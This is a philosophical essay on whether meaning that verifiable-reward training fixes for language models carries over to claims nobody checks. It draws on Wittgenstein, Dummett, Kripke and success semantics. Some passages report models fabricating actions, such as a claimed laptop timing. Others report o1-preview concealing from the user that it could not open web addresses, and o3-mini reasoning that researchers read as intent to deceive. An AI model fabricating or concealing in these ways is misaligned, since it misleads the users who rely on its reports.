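# Does meaning fixed by checked answers extend to claims nobody checks?

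## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to generate text. Since late 2024, developers have also trained many of these models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, rewarding them for correct answers. Nobody checks most of what these models then write for users.

When a user asks one such model for the sum of all the prime numbers below 20, it writes "The answer is 77." When another user asks whether a function runs fast enough, it writes "I timed this code on my laptop." In training, a program compared many sentences like the first with known answers, but nothing compared sentences like the second with what had happened. The second sentence is false, since the model has no laptop (testers reported claims of this kind from language models in 2025). But a sentence has to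 say something definite about the world to be false, and it is not obvious what gives either sentence that definite meaning. One candidate for the arithmetic sentence is the long record of checks in which right sums earned a reward and wrong ones did not. The laptop sentence has no such record. It is possible that the checks on sentences like the first also give the second its meaning, but that meaning may come from elsewhere, or the sentence may have none of its own.

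### Content and truth conditions

*Content* is what a mental state, an internal state of a machine or a sentence is about, together with what it represents as true of that thing. In *Success semantics*, Nanay (2012) says that explaining the content of a thought about a papaya means explaining the relation between the thought and the fruit. A claim's *truth conditions* are how the world would have to be for it to be true. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of the belief that today is sunny. Whether this belief is true depends on the weather, but also on its being about sunshine and not, say, heat. A true belief could be false in the same weather if its content were different.

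A state with truth conditions must be able to get things wrong. This rules out some simple theories, such as the theory that a belief means whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief that cats usually cause in her. On this theory, her belief means "a cat or a small fox", so she has made no mistake. The theory also fails for the laptop sentence. A question about running time regularly comes before that sentence, so it would mean something like "somebody has asked how fast this is" and would nearly always be true. Anyone who calls the sentence a false report of a timing must explain why its content differs from its usual cause.

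The encyclopedia also distinguishes two things a theory of content should explain: why a state has any content, and why it has that content rather than another. Both questions arise for the laptop sentence, which might have no content or might mean something other than what an English speaker takes it to mean.

### Grounding, and success as a source of it

*Grounding* is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the things it is about, independently of an outside interpreter. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem for AI by imagining a system that knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to other strings of characters, never to the things they refer to, such as a horse or a river.

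Researchers also use "grounding" for several other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, count five uses. Referential grounding, the connection from a representation to a thing in the world, is the one that matches Harnad's worry. The other four are links from a concept to sights and movements, from a word to other words, from one speaker's understanding to another's, and from a sentence to a store of recorded facts. These four connect representations to other representations, so they don't explain how any of them connects to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to language models, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

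The published version of the 2023 paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions under which a system that has processed only text could be connected to the world. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of human writers, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that the outputs are grounded, but by the people who produced the training text. In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious, and that the content need not match human concepts.

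Another proposal is that a model's internal states have content because their structure mirrors the world's, somewhat as a map's does. For instance, researchers have found a direction in a model's internal activity along which historical events lie in order of date. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such correspondences are easy to find, because with enough ingenuity one can map almost anything onto almost anything. On his account, a correspondence can ground content only if the system's use of it explains the system's success at some task.

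*Success semantics* is the theory that a belief's truth conditions are those under which actions based on it succeed. Suppose somebody wants cookies and opens the cupboard because she believes they are in there. She gets the cookies if they are there (and if nothing else goes wrong), so her belief is true if and only if they are there. The idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 described a chicken whose behaviour towards some caterpillars is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte made it a principle for all beliefs. As Nanay reports it, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any given desire, the action the belief and desire would together cause fulfils that desire. Ramsey had offered the idea only for some simple beliefs and set aside those that people express in words, which is a problem for anybody who wants to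 apply it to a machine whose acts are mostly strings of words.

### What the training checks

Training starts with *pretraining* on text. The model takes in a passage, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. At this stage, the model is scored only on how well it predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

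In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *verifiable reward* is a score that a program computes by checking an output against a known answer, a test or a proof checker. In a worked example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model lists eight primes, adds them up and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the boxed answer, compares it with the correct sum, 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known correct outputs.

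The *verified domain* of a model is the set of tasks on which training checked and rewarded its outputs. It can extend beyond mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal logic, games and factual questions that a database lookup can settle. The book notes that when tests are weak, a model may find a program that passes all of them but is still wrong.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, not on the steps that led to it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such rewards are attractive because, for many tasks, a trainer cannot easily demonstrate a good route to the answer but can tell whether the answer is right, so the trainer can let the model try its own routes. Verifiable rewards are often outcome rewards too, but a reward can be one without the other, as in the training that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1*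 (2025). R1 is a *reasoning model*, a language model trained, usually with outcome rewards, to write a long chain of thought before answering. For an early version, R1-Zero, the developers rewarded a correct final answer and the right format, and did not constrain the content of the reasoning before the answer.

The finished R1 also had to handle general requests, whose answers no program can check. DeepSeek had an older model compare pairs of responses, trained a reward model on 66,000 such pairs, and used its scores to reward helpfulness. The scores measure only how useful and relevant the final summary is to the user. This is an outcome reward, but it doesn't check whether the summary is true. An *unverified claim* is a statement of a kind that no training reward checked against the facts. R1's training shows that such a claim may still have been rewarded because a reward model scored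 it highly.

*Abstention* is declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Under a rule that pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it earns exactly what an error earns. DeepSeek's algorithm makes the effect easy to compute. It samples 16 answers to each question and gives answer *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

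which says how far the answer lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Suppose all 16 keep to the required format and four are right. The average reward for correctness is then 0.25. The right answers score about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6, whether they contain a wrong number or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with one chance in a hundred pays better on average than abstaining.

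Abstention also complicates the *hallucination rate*, the share of answers that are false and confidently given, because the rate depends on whether abstentions count in the total. Ten confident errors on a hundred questions make a rate of 10%, but if the model abstained on eighty of those questions, the same ten errors are half of the answers it attempted. *Calibration* is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is a separate measure, since a model that rarely errs may still misjudge when it errs.

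### Four questions about one sentence

People who discuss the false statements of language models tend to confuse four questions: whether the sentence has content, whether it is true, whether the model has the information, and whether the model says what it takes to be true.

A model has the information if its internal states or the text in its context contain what is needed to settle the question. Researchers look for this information in the internal states with a *probe*, a simple classifier that they train on those states to detect, for example, whether a statement is true. What a model takes to be so is whatever result or state guides the rest of its work on the question, such as the next steps in its reasoning. This phrase is not meant to imply that the model experiences believing.

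A sentence can be false even when it has content, everything needed to settle the matter is on the page, and the model reports the result it reached. This happens if the model lists all eight primes, adds them incorrectly, and reports the 75 it got. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that a representation can have content even if it is regularly wrong. Prey animals often represent a predator where there is none, since a false alarm harms them far less than a missed attack.

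Now suppose the model never works out which numbers are prime. The question happens to resemble an exercise about 7 times 11, and the model copies the answer to that exercise. "The answer is 77" is true and has content, and 77 is what the model takes the answer to be, but the model is right only by luck, because it has no information about the sum.

A case in which only sincerity fails is more contrived. The eight primes are again on the page and the model again gets 75 by a slip, but this time its instructions are to mislead the user, so it writes 77. It has the information and its sentence is true, but it takes that sentence to be false. In practice, an insincere statement is usually false as well. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a 2024 test in which researchers asked o1-preview, an early reasoning model, for a brownie recipe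 with online references. The model acknowledged in its chain of thought that it could not open web addresses, but did not tell the user. Such cases are hard to classify without a visible chain of thought. Halstead and Westover point out that when a non-reasoning model claims to have finished a task beyond its abilities, the cause may be error, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deliberate deception. In the reasoning of o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, they often found what they read as intent to deceive.

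Content is the hardest to remove while keeping the other three, because a string that says nothing cannot be true, and nobody can be sincere or insincere in producing it. The closest case is one where the other three hold only on a reader's interpretation. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described such a case in 2020. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then starts answering in place of one castaway. Suppose it sends "Coconuts float." The other castaway reads a true statement, the octopus's record of past signals favours that string over "Coconuts sink", and the octopus is not concealing anything. If Bender and Koller's intuition is right, the message is about coconuts only for the castaway. People disagree about whether a language model is in the octopus's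 position.

The laptop sentence is a *fabrication*, a specific false statement that a model presents as fact. The term includes reports of actions the model never took. Calling the sentence a fabrication means that it is false, but doesn't settle whether the model has the information that no timing took place, or whether the model is saying what it takes to be true. It also assumes that the sentence has truth conditions, but leaves open whether these belong to the model's own states or only to the English words as a reader understands them.

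### Carry-over and transfer of skill

*Carry-over* is the extension of content from the verified domain to unverified claims. It is easily confused with *transfer of skill*, a gain in accuracy on tasks outside the verified domain. On skill, Lambert reports that improvements on the training questions generalise to new questions and to some domains the models have never seen. But the DeepSeek team found that R1-Zero, which was trained on a narrow range of reasoning problems, did poorly at writing and at open-ended factual questions.

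Neither finding settles whether content carries over. Training on algebra might make a model date churches more accurately, even though its earlier, less accurate dates were already about the same churches. The octopus might get better at satisfying the castaway and still mean nothing by "coconut". Content could also carry over completely without any change in accuracy. "I timed this code on my laptop" would then have truth conditions and be false every time the model wrote it. A change in the share of false answers is primarily evidence about accuracy, and drawing a conclusion about content from it requires a further argument.

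There are three candidate answers to the question about the two sentences. The first is that the content the checks fixed for the model's words and internal states carries over to sentences nobody checks, and the laptop sentence has truth conditions partly for that reason. The second is that this content doesn't carry over, so "The answer is 77" has truth conditions of its own, while the laptop sentence has only those a reader gives it. The third is that something other than reward fixed the content, such as the human text used in pretraining, so both sentences would have their truth conditions even if no program had ever checked an answer.

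## 1950s to 1980s: can words learned on checkable cases apply to uncheckable ones?

People learn many of their words in situations where somebody can correct them. A child at a window says "It's raining", and a parent looks out and agrees or disagrees. Later, the child talks about rain that fell before anyone existed to see it, and nobody can check what the child says. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers argued about what gives such sentences their meaning. Ludwig Wittgenstein, Michael Dummett and Saul Kripke each raised problems for the easy answer, which is that the child goes on using the word in the same way.

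### Five o'clock on the sun

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein discusses someone who claims to understand what it is for another person to be in pain, because the other person simply has the same thing he himself has often had. Wittgenstein compares this to explaining "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is 5 o'clock here. The listener knows what 5 o'clock is here and has often used the words "the same time", but she still doesn't know what the sentence means.

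The explanation fails because it depends on what the listener wanted to find out. She can infer that it is the same time here and on the sun if it is 5 o'clock in both places, but she must already know when it is 5 o'clock on the sun. People on Earth set their clocks roughly by the sun's position in the sky, and someone on the sun would have no such position to use. Somebody could decree that the sun keeps Greenwich time, which would give the sentence a use, but that use would come from the decree rather than from the word "same".

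A vivid mental picture doesn't help either. One can imagine a grandfather clock on the sun with its hands at 5 and still not know when to call "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" true. Wittgenstein thinks "above" and "beneath" are a better example. Everyone has a clear idea of these words, which seems to imply that people on the far side of the globe are beneath us. We may say so, but then we must let them say the same about us. The words do extend to this new case, but people have to use them differently, because who is beneath whom now depends on who is speaking.

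In Wittgenstein's view, when we insist that the digits 7777 either occur somewhere in the expansion of π or don't, we are only picturing a row of digits that somebody could look along from end to end. He thinks we can't tell from this picture how to apply it. Insisting that it either is or isn't 5 o'clock on the sun is similar.

People can disagree about what counts as going on in the same way, even after plenty of practice. Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and whose teacher has tested him up to 1000. Asked to go on, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he answers that he did go on in the same way. Showing him the old examples again won't help, because they fit what he did. He naturally understands "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". The teacher can't settle the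 matter by telling him to keep doing the same thing, because what counts as the same depends on which rule he is following.

Wittgenstein allows us to say that the order "add 2" determines every step for a group of people if their training leads them all to take the same step at the same point. He also distinguishes teaching that applies only to the examples given from teaching that "points beyond" them. A teacher who runs out of reasons for writing 1002 after 1000 can only say that this is simply what he does. That is enough for the series, since nearly everyone with the same training does the same. But training with clocks on earth produces no shared reaction to "5 o'clock on the sun".

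### Dummett's challenge

Dummett took from Wittgenstein the idea that meaning is use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that, on this view, somebody knows the meaning of a word if she can use it correctly. Dummett used the idea to argue against *realism*, here the view that every sentence that isn't vague is either true or false, even if nobody could ever find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) gives the example "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock." A realist holds that this sentence is either true or false, even though the evidence is almost certainly gone.

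The argument against realism runs as follows:

1. People understand some sentences that they have no method of deciding. (This is the opening premise in *The challenge for realism*, a chapter of a book on Dummett.)
2. To understand a sentence is to know its truth conditions.
3. If realism is right, the truth conditions of an undecidable sentence can hold without anyone being able to detect it.
4. Whatever belongs to understanding a sentence must be able to show in how people use it.
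5. People use sentences in response to evidence. They assert a sentence when the evidence favours it, deny it when the evidence is against it, and otherwise say that they don't know.
6. No response to evidence can show a grasp of conditions that might hold without any evidence.

So nobody's understanding of the Socrates sentence includes grasping the truth conditions that the realist assigns to it. Since people do understand the sentence, either premise 2 or realism must be false. Dummett's anti-realist keeps premise 2 and changes the notion of truth, so that a sentence is true only if available evidence would justify asserting it.

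Much depends on premise 4, which Dummett defends by pointing out that language is an instrument of communication. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compares a statement to a chess piece, which can do only what the rules allow. On this view, two people who use a sentence in exactly the same way mean the same by it, because any further meaning that existed only in one speaker's mind could never be communicated. A related argument is that if even competent adults can't detect whether a sentence's truth conditions hold, it is hard to see how a child could learn from those adults which conditions go with which sentence.

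Suppose somebody dies without ever having faced danger. A realist may hold that she was either brave or not, though nobody will ever know. For the anti-realist, nothing makes either statement true. Dummett's argument doesn't require the anti-realist to call such statements meaningless, since Premise 1 grants that people understand undecidable sentences, and anybody who understands "brave" knows what evidence of bravery would look like. A teaching handout on Dummett, *The reality of the past* (2023), goes further and concludes that for the anti-realist "Yuma is brave", said of an untested dog, is meaningless.

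The dispute affects which proofs people may accept. Take the question whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can ever be rational. A short proof that it can starts from the number √2 raised to the power √2, which is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, it is itself an example. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again:

$$\left(\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,2} = 2$$

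Either way there is an example, but the proof doesn't show which of the two it is, and in 1928 nobody knew. A realist would have said even then that one particular pair of numbers was the answer. Intuitionists, the mathematicians whose work inspired Dummett, did not accept such arguments, because they held that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it. In 1934 Gelfond and Schneider independently settled the matter by proving a theorem that implies the starting number is irrational. So the question could be decided, though in 1928 it would have been hard to distinguish from one that nobody could ever decide.

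Some realists deny premise 6. HosseinKhani reports John McDowell's reply that people show their grasp of undecidable truth conditions through their ordinary practice of asserting such sentences in suitable circumstances. Suppose a historian finds a letter from somebody who sat up with Socrates that night and heard him sneeze, and she then asserts the sentence. We would naturally describe her as asserting something about a sneeze, not about a letter. Dummett could answer that she has learned only which evidence entitles her to the sentence, and that her behaviour fits this description equally well. The two sides disagree about how much a speaker's behaviour must show. McDowell's reply succeeds if her behaviour only has to be what we would expect from somebody who grasps the realist's truth conditions. It fails if her behaviour has to rule out every other account of what she grasps, but few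 claims about what anybody understands would pass that test.

Dummett himself doubted that the argument works everywhere. In a 1992 lecture, which *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”* quotes, he looked back on his work as an inquiry into how far the argument could be pushed. He thought it was not credible that the argument was worthless in every context, and almost as unlikely that it was right in all of them.

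### The past tense

Realists also have a reply that explains how somebody could come to grasp truth conditions that nobody can check. If somebody truly says "It is raining" on Monday, then "It rained yesterday", said in the same place on Tuesday, is also true. Dummett discussed this reply in "The Reality of the Past" (1969) and called such a connection a *truth-value link*. The link doesn't involve evidence. In Dummett's example, he is in his college room in 1969, so it will be true in 1970 that he was there. The guide points out that this would hold even if a bomb fell on Oxford in the meantime and destroyed every record of his movements.

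On this account, the child at the window needs to learn only how to use "It is raining", where her parents can correct her, and how the past tense is linked to the present. Together these give her truth conditions for "It rained", even for days whose weather left no trace. She can show that she has mastered the link by reasoning with it, as people do all the time.

The handout also gives a realist argument about sentences that contain other sentences. People normally assert "Kant cried on 1 January 1800" only if they have some record of it, but someone with no evidence either way can still accept "If Kant cried on 1 January 1800, he made some sounds then." According to the realist, anyone who judges the longer sentence true must allow that the shorter one inside it has a truth value, even if she isn't entitled to assert it.

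Dummett's anti-realist accepts the link but disputes what kind of truth it passes on. When the child learned the past tense, she learned to back up her statements with memories, puddles and records. So, he argues, the only notion of truth she could have acquired for them is being justified by evidence. This appears to lead to a contradiction. Suppose every trace of Monday's rain vanishes overnight, including everyone's memories. The link implies that Tuesday's sentence "It rained yesterday" is true. But nobody on Tuesday has any evidence for it, so it isn't true by the anti-realist's own standard.

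He escapes the contradiction by judging both sentences on the evidence available when he speaks, or later. On Monday he can see the rain, so he says that Tuesday's "It rained yesterday" will be true, even if nobody will then be able to justify it. On Tuesday he has no evidence of rain, so he doesn't assert "It rained yesterday" or accept that Monday's "It is raining" was true. He treats the two sentences alike on each day, so he never breaks the link.

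The realist will object that the anti-realist's verdict on Monday's weather has changed although the weather on Monday has not. To avoid this objection, the anti-realist must refuse to compare the two verdicts from a standpoint outside both days. According to the guide, both sides accept that if a statement is true, something makes it true. The realist thinks that thing can lie anywhere in time, while the anti-realist thinks it must be among the evidence available now or in the future. On the anti-realist's view, the same words therefore express different things at different times, and nobody on Tuesday can say exactly what a speaker said on Monday. Dummett calls this taking time seriously, but he doesn't side with either view.

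Dummett also describes a milder anti-realist, who accepts that every statement about the present is true or false but thinks of the past as a set of possible histories that fit the present evidence. The guide's example is the two princes who died in the Tower of London. Richard III killed them in some histories, and Henry, Earl of Richmond, killed them in others. They died in every history, so "They died" is simply true. "Richard killed them" is neither simply true nor simply false, but "Either Richard killed them or he didn't" is true because it holds in every history.

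These answers are consistent, though they have serious drawbacks. They also show that the link doesn't refute anti-realism on its own, since it matches the truth values of two sentences without specifying what truth is for either. But the case for extending meaning to claims about past rain is still much stronger than the case for extending it to claims about the time on the sun. People have an established way of getting from "It is raining" to "It rained", which they can test wherever puddles or memories survive, but they have no such way of getting from "5 o'clock here" to "5 o'clock on the sun".

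### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke turned Wittgenstein's example of the pupil into a general puzzle. He presented the argument as it had struck him when he read Wittgenstein, but didn't endorse it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out. The puzzle arises even for simple sums that nobody has done yet, so it doesn't depend on sentences that nobody could check.

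Suppose that somebody has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke invents another function, *quus*, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For 12 + 30, plus and quus both give 42, because both numbers are below 57. They agree on every other sum she has done for the same reason. She has never done 68 + 57, for which plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. When asked, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that she has always meant quus by "+", so she should answer 5 if she wants to keep to her past meaning. Kripke admits that the suggestion is crazy, but if it is wrong, some fact about her must make it wrong.

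According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows her a perfect memory and full access to her own mind and behaviour, so the problem is not that the fact is hard to discover. She can't appeal to a general instruction she once gave herself, such as to count the two groups together, because she has also applied "count" to only finitely many groups, and the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way. Kripke also requires the fact to show why 125 is the answer she *should* give, not just the one she will give.

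This argument applies to tried cases as well as untried ones, so it cannot show that words have a definite meaning only in the tried ones. If nothing makes "+" mean plus and not quus, then even "12 + 30 = 42" has no definite content, although it is true on both readings. The sceptic concludes that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air", a result Kripke calls insane and intolerable.

Many philosophers have replied that what she means depends on what she is disposed to answer. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and she can be disposed to answer 125 before anyone asks. This reply rules out quus as Kripke first defines it. But the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for any human being to add in a lifetime, and she has no disposition to give the sum of such numbers. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass on Earth would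 also break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there, and suggests that her disposition extends to huge numbers in a similar way. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would not have to change to break there, whereas she might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but neither that nor the sums she would give shows much about her as she is.

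The main objection to the dispositional reply applies even to small numbers. Suppose a man regularly forgets to carry, and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions fix what he means, he means some other function and is right. Jared Warren (2020) therefore counts only the answers a person would give when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. The encyclopedia's objection is that somebody who meant a function like quus, but kept giving the sum by mistake, would have exactly the same disposition as somebody who meant addition. To exclude her, Warren would have to make it one of the normal conditions that the person means addition, which is what he set out to explain. On this simple theory, meaning depends only on a person's answers, whereas on success semantics it also depends on whether her actions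 get her what she wants.

David Lewis (1983) accepted the naive reply that adding large numbers is going on as before, while "quadding" them is doing something different. To support this, he needed an account of what makes things the same, and he based it on the world rather than on the speaker. Some properties are more *natural* than others, in that the things that have them really are alike. Being green, for example, is more natural than being green before a certain date and blue afterwards. On his view, when two meanings fit everything a speaker has done, she means the more natural one. Quus is less natural than plus because its definition joins two different cases with an "or", so she means plus.

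Lewis had independent reasons to believe in natural properties, since he also used them to explain what laws of nature are. The main objection, from Boghossian, is that it isn't clear how they help with arithmetic. Naturalness is supposed to explain why some things resemble each other and why some regularities are laws, and no obvious version of the idea also covers mathematical functions. Other critics observe that people usually know what they mean without working it out. A woman who answers 125 doesn't first consider which of two functions is more natural. This objection seems weaker, since a fact can help fix what she means without being her reason for the answer.

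Kripke also describes a way to live with the sceptic's conclusion. On this "sceptical solution", no fact about her makes it true that she means addition, but other people may say she does as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough. This explains how a community can tell people who add from people who "quadd". It helps less with sums that nobody in the community has done, because the others have no answers for hers to agree with.

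### What a defender of extension must supply

For meaning to extend from checked cases to unchecked ones, the two must at least share some component besides the word itself. Correcting a child about which banks lend money, however often, would not teach her what a river bank is. The shared component could be an ability that a person uses in both cases, or an internal representation in a language model.

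The defender also needs a rule that derives the new sentence's truth conditions from its familiar parts. "5 o'clock" and "on the sun" are both familiar, but no rule combines them. The past tense does have a rule, and people can learn it and be corrected about it using only days when rain left puddles, then apply it to days that left no evidence of whether it rained. So a rule can be well tested even though some of the sentences it covers never will be.

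Even with both of these, the defender needs a reason to prefer the straightforward continuation to its rivals. Every checked past use of "It rained" also fits the reading "There is evidence that it rained." This rival is harder to dismiss than quus. Its rule doesn't change at an arbitrary point, so Lewis's preference for natural meanings doesn't obviously count against it. Dispositions don't obviously help either, since people who lack evidence are disposed to say that they don't know, whichever of the two they mean.

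Anyone who grants that "12 + 30 = 42" is about addition, not just the defender, needs a reason to prefer plus to quus, and has to explain why that reason should stop applying at 57. If the reason is how natural addition is, it still applies from 57 onwards. The record of checked answers alone does stop there, but it fits quus just as well, so it can't be a reason to prefer plus.

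## 1927 to 2018: how far success in action fixes content

A record of somebody's answers can fit both plus and quus. Success semantics uses a record that also includes what she wanted and whether she got it. Philosophers still disagree about how many of her beliefs get their content this way.

### Ramsey's chicken and Ramsey's sentences

In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore, Ramsey describes a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. He points out that we can say the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it behaves in this way. Its behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggests that, in general, if some actions are useful exactly when *p* is the case, we might call those actions a belief that *p*.

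Ramsey then drops the subject, saying that "it is not what I wish to discuss here". He says only that he prefers to discuss beliefs that people express in words or other symbols and consciously assert or deny, but Nanay takes this as an explicit claim that nobody should extend the account to such beliefs. On his last page, Ramsey even says that the meaning of a sentence is to be defined by the actions that asserting it would lead to, or more vaguely by its possible causes and effects. He feels certain of this, "but of nothing more definite".

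His account of beliefs held in words bears more directly on untested claims than the chicken does. He assumes that each name means an object and doesn't try to explain how. He then gives rules for the logical words, such as "not", which doesn't name anything. Somebody who believes "not-*p*" rules out the possibilities that "*p*" allows and allows those that "*p*" rules out. Very roughly, she acts without regard to the possibilities she has ruled out. So anyone who has mastered "*p*" and "not" can understand "not-*p*" without being taught it separately.

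Ramsey treats the general sentence "All swans are white" as a claim about each thing there is, including things the speaker has never heard of. If somebody replies that a particular swan in Perth is black, he contradicts her, even if she didn't know that the swan existed. So her sentence was already about that swan, although she had never done anything that depended on its colour. But the content of her sentence depends on the content that "swan" and "white" already have. Ramsey doesn't say where simple words like these get their content, though an account like the one he gave of the chicken could help explain it.

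### Whyte's principle

Whyte's principle of 1990, which extends the idea to every belief, can be put as a formula. If *A*(*B*, *D*) is the action that belief *B* and desire *D* would together cause, then *p* is the truth condition of *B* when

$$\text{for every desire } D,\quad p \text{ guarantees that } A(B,D) \text{ fulfils } D.$$

Strictly, *p* has to be the weakest condition that guarantees success. If "There is a desk in the room" guarantees success, then so does "There is a desk in the room and it is Tuesday", but the belief isn't about what day it is.

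*Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017), a master's thesis that defends a version of Whyte's theory, gives the example of someone who believes there is a desk in her room. If she wants exactly one desk, she turns down a friend's offer of another. If she wants to write a letter, the same belief sends her to her room. These actions have different results, but both succeed only if the desk is there. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel, 2004) identifies a belief's truth condition with the condition for success that stays the same no matter what the person wants.

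The word "would" in the principle extends it to actions that nobody performs. Suppose a man thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but his watch is an hour fast, so he catches it. If only this action counted, his false belief would look true. But the belief would also cause many other actions, such as telling a friend when to come to the station, and most of those would fail.

The principle also presupposes that desires have content, since it refers to what fulfils them. Whyte proposed in 1991 that a basic desire is for whatever would both make it go away and reinforce the behaviour that led to this outcome. An example in *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* shows why he needed both parts. A pint of sour milk may well end somebody's desire for food, but it won't encourage her to drink sour milk the next time she is hungry. A harder case is somebody who wants real cherries and can't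 tell them from imitation ones. The imitations would end her desire and reinforce what she did to get them, although they aren't what she wanted.

### Solving for several beliefs at once

Actions rarely depend on one belief alone. Somebody may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard but fail to get them because she is wrong about which room the cupboard is in. As Simon Blackburn put it, there may be any amount of "rubbish in her head". So the truth of a single belief doesn't seem to guarantee that an action will succeed.

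The standard reply, for which Nanay cites David Papineau (1993), is to treat the actions as simultaneous equations. Each equation relates an action's success to the truth of all the beliefs behind it. A belief behind several actions must make the same contribution to each, so one can work out its content by comparing them. Rumfitt's *Tempered Pragmatism* (2016) discusses an example from D. H. Mellor, in which a man walks to a pub for a cider because he believes that it is open and that it has cider. One can't tell the two beliefs apart from this walk alone. But if he wanted a beer, his belief that the pub is open would still be part of why he went, and his belief about cider would not.

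Suppose a woman has three beliefs, X, Y and Z. We know which of them led her to do what, but not what any of them is about. The candidates are that the shop is open today, that it sells bread, and that she has £5 in her purse. Each belief has exactly one of these as its content, and nothing else goes wrong.

| What she does | Beliefs behind it | It succeeds if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the shop to buy a loaf | X, Y, Z | the shop is open, it sells bread, and she has £5 |
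| Orders a loaf on the shop's website for tomorrow, to pay in cash at her door | Y, Z | the shop sells bread and she has £5 |
| Runs into the shop to get out of the rain | X | the shop is open |

There are six ways to match the beliefs with the candidates, and the walk to the shop fits all six. The order from the website doesn't depend on whether the shop is open today, so Y and Z must be about the bread and the money, and X must be the belief that the shop is open. Her dash out of the rain confirms this. But either Y or Z could still be the belief about the money, and repeating these three actions wouldn't settle which. Then she sets out to repay a friend £5, acting on Z alone. This succeeds if and only if she has the money, so Z is about the money and Y is about the bread.

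The illustration is easier than real life because it starts with a short list of candidates. If any condition may be the content of a belief, Y could also be the belief that *if* she has £5, the shop sells bread. Together with Z, this still amounts to her having £5 and the shop selling bread. To exclude it, we need an action that depends on Y but not on Z. Suppose she tells a neighbour, who has his own money, where to buy a loaf. Her advice fails if the shop doesn't sell bread, even if her purse is empty and the "if" belief is therefore true. This is why Whyte, as Shojaeenejad explains, looked for what is common to the success conditions of every *possible* set of beliefs that includes the one in question.

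Rumfitt raises a related worry about a suggestion of Michael Dummett's. The belief that it is raining leads someone who wants to stay dry to put on a hat, but it would lead someone who wants to do public penance to stand bareheaded in the market-place. Rumfitt points out that working out from these two actions that the belief is about rain takes for granted what the people's other beliefs are about. The method of simultaneous equations is meant to avoid this assumption by solving for all the beliefs together. It can do so only if the beliefs occur in enough different combinations and something else has already given the desires their content.

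### From tested beliefs to an untested one

The same comparisons apply to parts of beliefs. Whyte suggested that a concept refers to an entity if that entity occurs in the truth conditions of every belief containing the concept. For example, the beliefs that the shop is open and that the shop sells bread share a concept, and the shop occurs in the truth conditions of both.

Suppose the woman has also acted on the belief that the library is open, by going there to return a book. One day she comes to believe that the library sells bread, but she never acts on it. Both parts of this belief occur in beliefs she has acted on, and they are combined in the same way as the parts of "The shop sells bread". So the belief has a truth condition even though no action ever tested it. It is true if and only if the library sells bread, and presumably it is false.

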